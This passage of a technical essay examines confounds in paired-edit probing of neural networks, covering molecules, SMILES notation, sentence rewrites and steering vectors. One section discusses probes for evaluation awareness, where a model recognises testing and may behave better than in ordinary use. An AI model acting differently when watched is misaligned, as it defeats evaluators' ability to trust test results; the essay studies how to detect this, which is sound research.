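Deleting a nitro group always shortens the string, so the average difference over nitro pairs may point partly along a direction for string length. A researcher could find that direction from unedited molecules and calculate its cosine with the average difference. Subtracting the estimated effect of length is riskier, because the estimate would come from unedited molecules, where longer strings also tend to have more rings and branches. The adjustment would then bring back the kind of correlation that editing was meant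 to avoid. Sham edits of several sizes would give a better estimate because they change the length on purpose.

### Targeted and random edits

In *Counterfactual NMR*, Di Vita compared targeted edits with random ones on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data. NMR records how atomic nuclei respond to radio waves in a magnetic field, and the positions of the peaks help chemists work out a molecule's structure. Di Vita edited one peak at a time, within the range where chemists expect a given chemical group to appear, and measured how the network's predicted probability for that group changed. The random edits were limited to the same range.

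On borderline cases, where the initial prediction was between 0.35 and 0.65, targeted edits raised the probability of a ketone by an average of 0.336 and flipped the prediction in 68% of cases. For alcohols, the figures were 0.272 and 80%. Random edits had between a quarter and a half of the effect of targeted ones. Without that baseline, a reader might have attributed the whole change to the network's knowledge of chemistry.

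Even the ratio may be biased in favor of the targeted edits, because a search picked them for raising the predicted probability the most with a small change. The best of many edits will usually outperform a random one, whatever the network has learned. The same comparison would be fairer in a paired probing study, which fixes its edits before measuring anything. That study would have to compare representations, whereas Di Vita measures only predictions.

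### Rewriting twice

When a language model makes the edit, many off-target changes are habits of the rewriter. Asked to change only the sentiment of a review, GPT-4o nearly always corrects the typos as well. *RATE* deals with this by using its second rewrite, the one that undoes the first, in place of the original text. For a text that has the attribute, the two estimates of its effect are

single rewrite: score(original) − score(rewrite)

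double rewrite: score(rewrite of the rewrite) − score(rewrite)

Both texts in the double version have been through the rewriter, so the corrected typos cancel.

Reber and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates moved away from zero.

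Simple comparisons of existing texts had suggested that real reward models strongly favour long answers. The corrected double-rewrite estimates for length were much smaller, so the apparent preference may come mostly from other qualities of the longer answers.

The proof that the method works assumes that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption fails if, for example, a rewriter lengthens a text to make it more helpful and shortens it to make it less helpful. Rewriting the text more times then does not remove the change in length from the comparison.

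Deleting a functional group fails in the same way. Deleting the nitro group from nitrobenzene also removes three atoms, and adding the group back restores the original molecule exactly, so the double edit gives the same answer as the single one. Rewriting twice corrects only for accidental changes made by the rewriter, and a deletion algorithm doesn't make any.

The second assumption is also harder to meet for representations than for scores. A reward model typically calculates its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last representation, so effects that add up in the representation also add up in the score. But effects can interact in the representation and still add up in the score, if the interactions contribute nothing to the weighted sum. Good results with double rewrites on scores may therefore not carry over to probing.

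### Prompts paired to isolate truth or deception

Researchers often use pairs of prompts to find directions in language models for truth, deception or awareness of being tested. The unintended changes are harder to list for prompts than for molecules, because changing one word can alter the topic, the tone and the likely answer.

Contrast-consistent search turns each question into two statements with opposite answers and looks for a direction that gives them opposite scores, in the hope that this direction represents truth. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to each film review giving a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice. The method then tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They also proved that many features other than truth satisfy the method's conditions.

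Both statements in a pair contained the same opinion, so the edit did not cause the failure. The method had no labels showing which statement was true, and it found a prominent feature that fit its objective. Averaging labelled differences avoids this failure because the researcher decides which statement in each pair comes first, but the result can still reflect any other property that changes along with truth.

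For example, changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Spain" makes the sentence false, but it also replaces a familiar combination of words with a less familiar one. Adding negation separates the two:

| | "is in" | "is not in" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | true | false |
| Paris, Spain | false | true |

Subtracting the representation of the Spain sentence from that of the France sentence gives one difference vector per column. If the representation tracks only truth, the two vectors should point in opposite directions, because the France sentence is true in the first column and false in the second. If it tracks only how familiar the pairing of names is, they should point in the same direction. If it tracks both, half the difference between the vectors estimates the effect of truth, and half their sum estimates the effect of familiarity.

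Experiments on deception need a similar control. Changing the instruction from "be honest" to "lie" changes the wording of the prompt and usually the truth of the answer, as well as any intention to mislead. A third prompt could openly ask for false statements, to be used in a quiz where players spot the mistakes. A direction that responds equally to the lie and the quiz probably tracks falsehood rather than deception.

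### Prompts paired to isolate awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for it with a probe and 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one presents it as ordinary use, for example as a user's request for help, and the other presents it as a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark. They also match in style, length and topic, and the paper concludes that the probe is unlikely to have picked up unrelated features.

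The matching rules out the cruder explanations, but the test prompts may still share a small set of words, such as "benchmark" and "test". A direction that detected those words would separate the pairs as well as one that detected the situation. A sham pair could use the same words in an ordinary request, such as one for help revising for a school test.

A more common way to build such probes is to compare benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that this mixes two things, because benchmark questions also have a distinctive format. It therefore varies them separately:

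- **Test in benchmark format:** questions from standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K
- **Test in casual format:** opening turns from MuTual, a dataset of conversations
- **Ordinary use in benchmark format:** real user requests that a language model has rewritten to look like benchmark questions
- **Ordinary use in casual format:** real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats

A factorial design, like the one Friston and colleagues used for the brain, can vary benchmark format separately from whether the input is a test. Suppose a probe's score rises by 3 when the input is in benchmark format and by 1 when it is a test. Comparing tests with ordinary use in the same format shows a difference of 1. The usual comparison, between benchmark questions and casual requests, also changes the format, so it shows a difference of 4. That seems to be strong evidence of evaluation awareness,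 although 3 of the 4 points come from format.

The four sets are not edited copies of one another, so their topics can differ too. The casual tests also represent real tests poorly, because an opening line of conversation may not suggest that anyone is testing the model. A low probe score on those prompts could mean that the probe detects only format, or that the prompts contain nothing else to detect.

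Even when pairs are well matched, researchers still have to choose the wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that an evaluation can be announced in many ways and the usual method has no rule for choosing among them. The paper finds that different prompts rank models differently, so one model can seem more aware of testing than another with one prompt and less aware with the next. Averaging over many prompts fixes this, but adding more test items does not, because they all depend on the same prompt. The paper also recommends scoring a content-free direction in the same way, which would serve much the same purpose as a sham edit. The problem probably extends beyond evaluation awareness, since researchers build directions for truthfulness and for refusing requests with the same subtraction and the same freedom to choose prompts.

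## Edited inputs unlike the training data

An edit can change only the intended property and still produce an input that a network would almost never receive otherwise. The Spanish algorithm turns *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("the woman gave birth to 6 babies") into *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("the man gave birth to 6 babies"). The new sentence is grammatical and differs only in the gender of the subject, but sentences like it are very rare in ordinary text. Amini and colleagues describe it as odd and unlikely, though still meaningful.

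Edited molecules can also be unlike the training data. Cyclohexene is a ring of six carbons with one double bond. Changing that to a triple bond gives cyclohexyne, `C1#CCCCC1`. The heavy atoms stay the same and every carbon still has four bonds, so a validity check accepts the result. But a triple bond pulls its neighbours towards a straight line, which puts a six-membered ring under great strain. Cyclohexyne reacts almost as soon as it forms, so collections of stable compounds are unlikely to include it. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows a triple bond in a ring among the outputs of MMACE, a program that makes small changes to a molecule to change a network's prediction.

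Distribution shift occurs when edited inputs differ from the kind of inputs in the training data. This problem is separate from off-target change. For example, deleting the nitro group from nitrobenzene removes three atoms, too many for a clean test, but it leaves benzene, one of the most familiar structures in chemistry.

### How unfamiliarity can imitate a property

The case for worrying about this has four steps:

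1. A difference vector shows a property's effect only if the network processes both inputs normally.
2. Networks may respond to unfamiliarity itself, whatever its cause.
3. If every edit makes the input less familiar, all the pairs share that response.
4. High directional agreement may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity.

Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the molecule has the group and 0 if not, and the second is 0 for familiar molecules and 3 for unfamiliar ones. If deleting the group always leaves an unfamiliar molecule, every pair gives

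(1, 0) − (0, 3) = (1, −3)

The mean pairwise cosine is 1, and the first principal component accounts for all the centred variance. But the cosine between this shared direction and the group's own direction, (1, 0), is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. A network that ignored the group would give a difference of (0, −3) for every pair, and the mean pairwise cosine would still be 1.

A probe trained on the pairs has the same weakness. When all the edits are deletions, every molecule without the group has been edited, so the probe can succeed by detecting signs of editing. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for nitro groups, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. Running the trained probe on unedited molecules without a nitro group would test for it. If the probe relies on signs of editing, it will misclassify many of these molecules as having a nitro group.

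There is good evidence for the second step in language models. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues compared sentences about events that were probable (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (snow), impossible (fire) or nonsensical (yesterday). They subtracted the representations of paired sentences and averaged the differences, as paired probing does. The resulting directions also sorted sentences from three other datasets, and in models with at least 2 billion parameters they did so at least as well as sentence probability did. The original sentences had about the same estimated frequency in all four categories, so the directions probably reflect more than how often a sentence occurs.

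If a gender edit regularly turned probable events into impossible ones, the average difference could include a direction for impossibility. This risk may be smaller in the Spanish study because its networks had far fewer than 2 billion parameters. Smaller models could separate nonsense from everything else, but only larger ones could also tell probable events from impossible ones.

The first step is harder to assess for molecules. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark of predictions for molecules outside the training distribution, covers more than 150 combinations of models and tasks. Even the best model's average error was three times as high on unfamiliar molecules as on familiar ones. In *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026), Sieben and Zimmermann found that a pre-trained model's advantage over an untrained one in predicting properties was much the same for molecules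 similar to the training molecules as for dissimilar ones. But both results concern predictions, and a representation could shift a long way without making the predictions worse.

The third step depends on the edit. Nitro groups are fairly uncommon, so deleting one may often make a molecule more like the training data. A shared response to that similarity would still add to the agreement, but the response would point in the opposite direction.

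### When breaking a correlation is the purpose

One reply is that edited inputs are supposed to be unusual. Ordinary sentences about childbirth nearly always have a feminine subject, so testing whether a network registers the gender or the topic requires a sentence that has one without the other.

Probability makes the connection precise. If r is the rest of the sentence, including the verb, changing the subject from feminine to masculine multiplies the probability of the sentence by

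p(m, r) / p(f, r) = p(m | r) / p(f | r)

If one in 1,000 sentences about giving birth has a masculine subject, the edited sentence is 999 times rarer than the original. For a sentence about writing code, the ratio might be close to 1 or even above it. If the ratio were the same in every context, gender would be independent of the rest of the sentence, and nobody would need edits to remove confounding. Edits are therefore most useful for the properties that produce the strangest inputs. (A ratio of zero violates positivity.)

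The reply works well when the parts of the edited input are familiar and only their combination is new. *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* uses common words in a common construction, so each part appears often in the training data. The network also computes a representation for any input, so the difference vector shows how the network responds to the edit even when the sentence is odd.

This reply works less well when the researcher wants to know how the network represents ordinary inputs. The network's response to a sentence about a man giving birth may not carry over to sentences about male and female programmers. The reply also fails when the edit is stranger than it needs to be. To test for triple bonds, a researcher could compare hexene (`C=CCCCC`) with hexyne (`C#CCCCC`), six-carbon chains that end in a double bond and a triple bond, respectively. Both are ordinary compounds, so the researcher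 doesn't need to put a triple bond in a small ring.

The Spanish gender probes, whose accuracy fell to around 60%, improved considerably when Amini and colleagues also trained them on edited sentences, although their accuracy stayed well below the original scores. This suggests that the drop was partly due to how the probes had been trained. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole image classifiers with remove-and-retrain, which deletes supposedly important pixels from the training images too and then trains a new network on them.

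### One molecule in many strings

Inputs to a chemical language model can also differ from its training data for reasons unrelated to chemistry. A molecule has many valid SMILES strings, but a model trained only on canonical SMILES has been trained on at most one of them. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026), Kenneth, Adams and colleagues tested how MoLFormer responds to non-canonical strings.

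The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. They trained one for each of layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 (the final layer) of MoLFormer. Each autoencoder described a 768-number MoLFormer vector with at most 128 of 3,072 features.

From 20,000 molecules, they made about 100,000 pairs of canonical and non-canonical strings. They also made about 300,000 pairs of valid and invalid strings by introducing one, two or four errors. The errors were of five kinds:

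- broken syntax, such as a bond symbol at the start of the string
- unmatched parentheses
- unclosed or misnumbered rings
- atoms wrongly marked as aromatic or non-aromatic
- atoms with too many bonds

For each string, they recorded each feature's highest value at any token. They then compared the two strings in each pair using cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both strings divided by the number active in either. On both measures, non-canonical strings, which are correct but alternative ways to write the same molecule, generally differed more from the originals than invalid strings did. Among the invalid strings, those with broken syntax differed most.

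The likely reason is that an invalid string keeps most tokens in their usual order, while a non-canonical string rearranges them. Many early features in MoLFormer track position. One becomes more active on carbon tokens towards the end of the string. Another position feature, in the first layer, was suppressed when a non-canonical string began with nitrogen instead of carbon.

Kenneth and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the features. In 21,545 pairs of strings with equal token counts, they replaced the values of the model's position features on the non-canonical string with those from the canonical string. They then counted the later features whose averages for the two groups of strings still differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Correcting the position features in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the number of other features that differed in layers 9 and 12. Correcting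 layer 6 as well left only one in layer 9 and none in layer 12. However, correcting layer 1 alone sharply increased the number of differences in layer 3, so the disturbance does not simply pass from one layer to the next.

The most relevant result for paired probing concerns feature 956 in the last layer, which was consistently more active for non-canonical strings and for every kind of invalid string. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect whether a string is canonical and valid. If all the edited strings in an experiment were unusual, this feature could help make their difference vectors point the same way, whichever functional group the researcher had removed.

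The comparison between non-canonical and invalid strings is not quite even, because a few errors change only a few tokens, while a rewrite can move nearly all of them. The study also covers only one model, and its similarities are between lists of features rather than the original vectors. But it does show that notation alone can have large effects, and paired edits can easily change the notation. For example, RDKit's canonical string for 4-nitrophenol, a benzene ring with a nitro group opposite a hydroxyl group, is `O=[N+]([O-])c1ccc(O)cc1`. There are two ways to write the molecule that remains after deleting the nitro group:

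| | String | Position of the hydroxyl oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `O=[N+]([O-])c1ccc(O)cc1` | token 13 of 17 |
| Nitro characters deleted | `c1ccc(O)cc1` | token 7 of 11 |
| Rewritten as canonical SMILES | `Oc1ccccc1` | token 1 of 9 |

Deleting the characters leaves a non-canonical SMILES string, which MoLFormer's training data would not contain. Rewriting it as canonical SMILES fixes this but moves the hydroxyl oxygen to the front of the string. The canonical version is usually better, although its difference vector still includes the effect of the new atom order.

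### Rewriting a molecule as a control

The same sensitivity is useful as a control. When a researcher writes one molecule in two ways, every chemical property stays the same, so the correct effect is zero and any difference between the representations comes from the notation. The correct effect of a sham edit is less certain, because even a good one changes the molecule and researchers can disagree about what that change should do.

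If rewriting a molecule's string without changing the molecule moves the representation about as far as deleting the nitro group, the length of the nitro difference is weak evidence about chemistry. The average difference between canonical and rewritten strings also gives a direction for unusual notation. A high cosine similarity between that direction and the nitro direction would suggest that the nitro direction may partly reflect notation.

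Sieben and Zimmermann included two such controls in a test of ten kinds of chemical edit, with 1,000 pairs for each kind. One control reordered the string, and the other replaced the lowercase notation for aromatic rings with alternating single and double bonds. For each kind of edit, they trained a classifier to distinguish the original molecules from the edited versions, and tested it on molecules not used in training. A representation unaffected by notation would give an AUC of 0.5 on the controls.

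Chemical fingerprints, which list the small groups of atoms in a molecule, passed this test because they are identical for every string of the same molecule. The researchers' own language models failed it, giving very different representations for different strings of the same molecule. Kenneth and colleagues had suggested that training on varied strings might reduce this sensitivity, but it made little difference in Sieben and Zimmermann's models.

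Sieben and Zimmermann found that their pre-trained models were also no better than an untrained one at distinguishing the chemical edits. They explain that an untrained model behaves roughly like a random linear function of the token counts, so the same change in tokens moves every representation in nearly the same direction.

Graph networks have no equivalent control. Most of them combine atoms with operations that do not depend on order, so by design every ordering of a molecule's atoms gives the same representation. This avoids the notation problem, but researchers must look elsewhere for an edit with a known effect of zero.

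Sentences have no exact equivalent either, since even a close paraphrase can change the emphasis. A researcher could instead make a sentence equally strange without changing the gender, as in *La mujer dio a luz a 600 bebés* ("the woman gave birth to 600 babies"). If the noun's representation moved in nearly the same direction as it did when the subject became a man, that direction would reflect implausibility more than gender.

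### Filling the gap with plausible fragments

Another approach is to make the edited molecules more realistic. Many methods for explaining a network's predictions hide part of a molecule by setting the features of its atoms to zero. The network then receives atoms unlike any in its training data, and the pattern of bonds still reveals the shape of the hidden part. Janisiów and colleagues replace the hidden part with generated fragments instead, which they call counterfactual masking. Their method has three steps:

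1. Remove the chosen part and keep the rest of the molecule, called the context.
2. Mark the atoms where the missing part was attached.
3. Sample several replacements from a generative model of p(x | C, A), where x is the new molecule, C is the context and A is the set of attachment points.

They tried two generators. CReM uses only fragments that appear next to the same arrangement of atoms in ChEMBL, a database of known compounds. DiffLinker, a diffusion model, gradually turns random noise into atoms placed between the remaining pieces.

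To test the method, the researchers found pairs of larger molecules that shared a substructure, and chose the pairs with the greatest difference in predicted solubility. They then masked everything the two molecules in each pair did not share. A perfect mask would hide all the differences, so the model would make the same prediction for both molecules.

| | One attachment point | Several attachment points | Either |
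|---|---|---|---|
| Difference with no masking | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.91 |
| Difference with features set to zero | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Difference with CReM fragments | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| Pairs for which CReM gave valid molecules | 88% | 53% | 65% |

The CReM fragments hid the differences better than zeros did, but more than half of the original difference remained in every column. The last column shows only a small improvement, which could partly reflect the pairs that CReM failed to complete. The evidence that the molecules were more realistic is stronger. Generated fragments produced representations closer to those of ordinary test molecules than zeroed features did, especially when the fragments came from CReM.

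In another experiment, Janisiów and colleagues masked the atoms that an explanation method had identified as important and checked whether the prediction moved in the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With Grad-CAM, the method that generally did best, the prediction moved as expected in 76% to 84% of cases when they set features to zero, 63% to 76% when they replaced the atoms with new fragments from CReM, and 54% to 59% when the fragments came from DiffLinker. The researchers suspect that zeroing does well because the remaining structure reveals information. The new fragments may also have had effects of their own that made the results less predictable.

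A probing study could borrow this method by replacing a nitro group with several generated fragments, rejecting any that contain nitro, and averaging the resulting representations. This would reduce the distribution shift but introduce new off-target changes, because each fragment has its own properties. Averaging weakens the effects of those properties but doesn't remove them.

A more serious problem is that the generator chooses fragments that suit the rest of the molecule. If polar fragments usually occur in polar molecules, it will put them there, which restores some of the correlation that editing was meant to break. Using the same set of replacements for every molecule would avoid this, but some of the edited molecules would be less typical.

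A probing study would also need to change the filtering step in the experiment with important atoms. Janisiów and colleagues discarded a new molecule if its replacement atoms pushed the prediction in the same direction as the originals, and more strongly. That suited their purpose, but selecting edits by the network's response would bias the result of a probing study. The editing tools have limits too. CReM handles gaps with more than two attachment points poorly, and it replaces a whole ring if any atom in it is to be masked. DiffLinker often produces chemically infeasible molecules.

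### Checking how unusual the inputs are

The most direct check is the likelihood of each edited input under a generative model. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2026), Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues define a "molecular surprise" score for their chemical language model:

surprise = −Σᵢ ln [exp Q(xᵢ) / Σₓ exp Q(x)]

Q(xᵢ) is the model's score for the token at position i, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token in the vocabulary. The fraction is the model's probability for the actual token, so improbable tokens raise the total. Wadell and colleagues used this total to measure the novelty of generated molecules, and it could also flag edited molecules that are less typical than their originals.

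The surprise score is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the string's length. A string of 14 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a surprise of about 7.2, while a string of 8 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a surprise of about 5.5, even though its tokens are less expected. Deleting a nitro group shortens the string, so researchers should compare the average surprise per token or compare each string with ordinary strings of the same length.

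Likelihood is a less reliable check for text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared sentences about possible but atypical events with sentences about impossible ones. Language models gave the impossible sentence's key word the higher probability more than half the time when that word was related to the context and the possible sentence's key word was not. "Babies" fits so well after "gave birth to" that a likelihood check might pass the sentence about the man. Directions like those of Lepori and colleagues could be a better check in larger models, and human ratings would be safer still.

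For graph networks, a researcher can train a diffusion model on ordinary molecules and have it reconstruct each edited one. A poor reconstruction suggests that the edited molecule is unlike those in the training data. Running the diffusion model on every molecule takes a lot of computation, so the method in *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (2024) compares each molecule with prototype graphs built in advance.

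Researchers can also measure the distance from each edited molecule's representation to its nearest neighbours among the training molecules. The comparison should be with ordinary molecules that lack the group, because otherwise the effect of removing the group would itself count as a sign of unfamiliarity. Fingerprints provide a second measure of distance that does not depend on the network under test.

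A researcher can rank the pairs by any of these scores and recalculate the average difference for, say, the most typical quarter. In the two-number example, suppose the response to unfamiliarity is only 0.5 in those pairs instead of 3. Their average difference is then (1, −0.5), and its cosine with the group's own direction rises from 0.32 to 0.89. A large change suggests that unfamiliarity affects the result, while a small one is reassuring. The typical pairs may differ from the rest in other ways too, so this check is better for finding a problem than for measuring its size.

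Editing in both directions can go further. Suppose some pairs come from deleting the group and others from adding it to molecules that lacked it, and the researcher always subtracts the molecule without the group from the one with it. In the example, the two kinds of pair give

deletion: (1, 0) − (0, 3) = (1, −3)

addition: (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3)

The average is (1, 0), which is the group's own effect. Half the difference (addition minus deletion) is (0, 3), which is the response to unfamiliarity. The calculation assumes that both kinds of edit produce equally unfamiliar molecules and that the group has the same effect in both sets. The additions must also use different molecules from the deletions, because restoring a deleted group only recreates the original molecule.

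The cancellation works only if the two kinds of pair have equal weight. In the Spanish study, Amini and colleagues edited sentences in both directions, but about 81% of the nouns in their training and development data were originally masculine. If edited sentences were equally unfamiliar in both directions, 62% of the response to unfamiliarity would remain in the average. They also made a balanced version of the data and found similar results, so unfamiliarity probably didn't affect their average difference much.

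## Why the same edit can act differently in different inputs

An average difference vector can fail to describe any of the pairs it was computed from. Suppose that removing a hydroxyl group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) gives the difference vector (2, 0) in half of a set of molecules and (0, 2) in the other half. The average is (1, 1), a direction in which no molecule's representation moved. Its cosine with every difference vector is 0.71, which looks like fairly good agreement. The mean pairwise cosine is about 0.5, but vectors scattered evenly around one direction could have the same mean. A histogram of the pairwise cosines would reveal the split, because every value is either 0 or 1.

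Each difference vector may be exactly right for its own molecule. The vectors differ because the edit's effect differs between molecules, so better edits would not remove the variation.

### One group, several effects

Chemists expect a hydroxyl group to behave differently in different molecules. It is about a million times more acidic on an aromatic ring, as in phenol, than on a carbon chain, as in ethanol. Phenol's pKa is about 10 and ethanol's is about 16, and each unit lower means an acid ten times stronger. When phenol loses the hydrogen, the negative charge left behind can spread into the ring, which makes the loss easier.

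A network that predicts acidity cannot treat every hydroxyl group alike. Benzyl alcohol and the three cresols are isomers, each made of a benzene ring, one extra carbon and a hydroxyl group. The hydroxyl is on the extra carbon in benzyl alcohol, which has a pKa of about 15, and on the ring in the cresols, which have pKas of about 10. Replacing the hydroxyl with hydrogen turns any of the four into toluene. If adding the hydroxyl to toluene always changed the representation by the same vector v, all four isomers would have the representation t + v, where t is toluene's representation, and the network would have to predict the same acidity for each.

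The four difference vectors could still point in exactly the same direction if their lengths differed, but the representations of all four isomers would then have to lie on one straight line from t. Imperfect agreement in direction can therefore reflect useful chemical detail as well as a messy edit.

### How averaging over atoms changes the effect

The architecture can also make an effect depend on the molecule. Take a graph network that averages its atom vectors, known as mean pooling. A molecule has n atoms, of which k belong to the group. Let ḡ be the mean vector of the group's atoms and r̄ the mean vector of the rest. Assume that the remaining atoms keep the same vectors after the edit, and ignore the added hydrogens. Then

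z = [kḡ + (n − k)r̄] / n

z' = r̄

v = z − z' = (k/n)(ḡ − r̄)

The factor k/n makes the difference vector shorter in larger molecules. For a nitro group (k = 3), k/n is 0.33 in a molecule of nine atoms and 0.10 in one of thirty. In two of the datasets that Akhondzadeh and colleagues used for pre-training, molecules average about 26 atoms, so k/n is about 0.12.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so k/n does not affect directional agreement, but r̄ does. Suppose ḡ is (2, 0), and the rest of the molecule averages (0, 1) in one molecule and (0, −1) in another. The difference vectors point along (2, −1) and (2, 1), and their cosine is only 0.6, even though the group's atoms have identical vectors in both molecules. If ḡ were (10, 0), the cosine would be 0.98. Agreement is therefore highest for groups whose atoms are very unlike the rest of the molecule. The nitro group, with its charged nitrogen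 and oxygen, may be one of them.

Some networks add up the atom vectors instead of averaging them. With sum pooling and the same assumptions, the difference is

v = [kḡ + (n − k)r̄] − (n − k)r̄ = kḡ

Neither the size of the molecule nor the rest of its structure appears in the result. With mean pooling, a researcher can get the same quantity by multiplying each representation by the number of atoms in its molecule before subtracting, since nz − (n − k)z' = kḡ.

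In a real network, the remaining atoms do not keep the same vectors, because they took in information from the group before the edit. If cᵢ is the change in the vector of remaining atom i, the sum-pooled difference becomes

v = kḡ + Σ cᵢ

An edit can change only the vectors of nearby atoms in a message-passing network, but it can change every atom's vector in a graph transformer. Because information passes between atoms, the group's mean vector ḡ also depends on its neighbours. Multiplying by the number of atoms removes the variation that comes from averaging and leaves the variation that reflects what the network computed about the group's surroundings.

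These formulas do not directly apply to the nitro and amide results, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues used virtual nodes unless they specified otherwise, and a virtual node's final vector is not a simple average of the atom vectors.

### Grammatical errors in 104 language models

Grammar provides a large test of how widely one direction applies. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 104 language models and 150,000 minimal pairs, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, 45 in Russian and 38 in Chinese. At five layers, the researchers subtracted the representation near the end of the ungrammatical sentence from the corresponding one for the grammatical sentence, then calculated the cosines between the difference vectors of different pairs.

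The English and Chinese datasets group their phenomena into broader categories, such as the rules for what a pronoun can refer to, and then into fields, such as syntax. Averaged over all the models, difference vectors from the same phenomenon agreed much more with each other than with those from other phenomena. This gap roughly halved for broader categories and halved again for fields. A direction for one specific kind of error is therefore plausible, but there is little sign of a direction for syntax errors in general.

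Shared vocabulary may explain some of the similarity between difference vectors within a phenomenon. One English pair contrasts "Even Sonia had often hidden" with the ungrammatical "Even Sonia had ever hidden". If many pairs for a phenomenon replace "often" with "ever", their difference vectors could be similar because of those two words, regardless of what the model has learned about grammar. Shared vocabulary could also explain a similarity across the dataset's categories. Zhou and colleagues found high similarity between a rule about what reflexive pronouns refer to, which the dataset classifies under syntax and semantics, and rules of pronoun agreement, which it classifies under morphology. Both involve words such as "themselves".

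Zhou and colleagues argue that subtracting the representations of two paired sentences cancels everything the sentences share, including their topic. If the cancellation were complete, the topic would not affect the difference vectors. But they found that pairs whose grammatical sentences had more similar meanings, as measured by a separate embedding model, tended to have more similar difference vectors, though the correlation was weak. They conclude that the representation of an error depends partly on its context. However, sentences for the same phenomenon often share a template, which would make both their meanings and their difference vectors alike. Measuring the correlation within each phenomenon would be a cleaner test.

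Which pairs had similar difference vectors also depended on the model. For each pair in a sample, Zhou and colleagues listed the 1% of other pairs with the most similar difference vectors in each model, then compared the lists. Two models' lists shared an average of 47% of their entries in English, 41% in Chinese and 14% in Russian, whereas random lists would share about 1%. The researchers attribute the differences between languages to how much of each language was in the models' training data.

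### When the average pushes the wrong way

Steering vectors test more directly whether an average difference applies to individual inputs. If the average describes a shared effect, adding it to the representations of new prompts should shift the model's behavior in the same direction for nearly all of them.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as willingness to accept changes to one's goals. They attached each answer to the question, recorded the two representations and averaged the differences across questions to get the steering vector. They then added multiples of this vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, while the model answered new questions, and measured the change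 in the gap between the two answers' scores. For many of the traits that were hardest to steer, the vector moved the gap in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

Some of the variation depended on the format of the question. For one trait, steering worked better when the intended answer was option B, and for another when it was option A. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random, so the letter was not a confounder. Randomising balances the contexts that go into the average, but the effect can still differ between them. If a vector raises the intended answer's score by 3 when that answer is option A and lowers it by 1 when it is option B, the average effect over a balanced set is a rise of 1, which is not the effect in either case.

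*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* followed up with the same Llama model and 36 datasets, and varied how the pairs were built. Its seven kinds of prompt used different combinations of an answer already attached, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. Each vector was built from 250 pairs and tested on 500 questions. Across datasets, 29% to 43% of questions moved the wrong way, but the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%, where the vector is as likely to push an answer the wrong way as the right way.

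Vectors for the same trait and questions but from different kinds of prompt had cosines with each other between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. The lowest cosines are probably due to where the researchers read the representation, which was at the answer when the prompt included one and at the end of the question otherwise.

Steering had larger average effects and was more reliable in datasets with higher directional agreement. In the six most steerable datasets, the individual difference vectors pointed in much the same direction as their average. In the six least steerable, their directions varied widely, and some were at right angles to the average.

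Braun checked whether the unreliable vectors came from using too few pairs. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs it was above 0.95. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which inflates these figures a little, but the averages were still fairly stable. Adding pairs makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the average describe individual inputs any better.

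Braun also found that the lengths of the difference vectors reveal disagreement. For any set of pairs,

(1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ‖ cos(vᵢ, v̄) = ‖v̄‖

If all the difference vectors have the same length, their mean cosine with the average vector is the average vector's length divided by their shared length. For example, the mean cosine is 0.5 when each vector is twice as long as the average vector. In Braun's data, the individual vectors were closer in length to the average vector in the datasets where steering worked well.

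The two studies share a lead author, a model and the datasets, so Braun's results are not an independent replication. The results also don't establish why agreement is low. Braun suspects that the model does not represent some traits as a single direction, but poorly matched pairs would also make the difference vectors point in different directions. Steering tests the model's answers, which also depend on whether later layers use the direction.

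### The linear representation hypothesis

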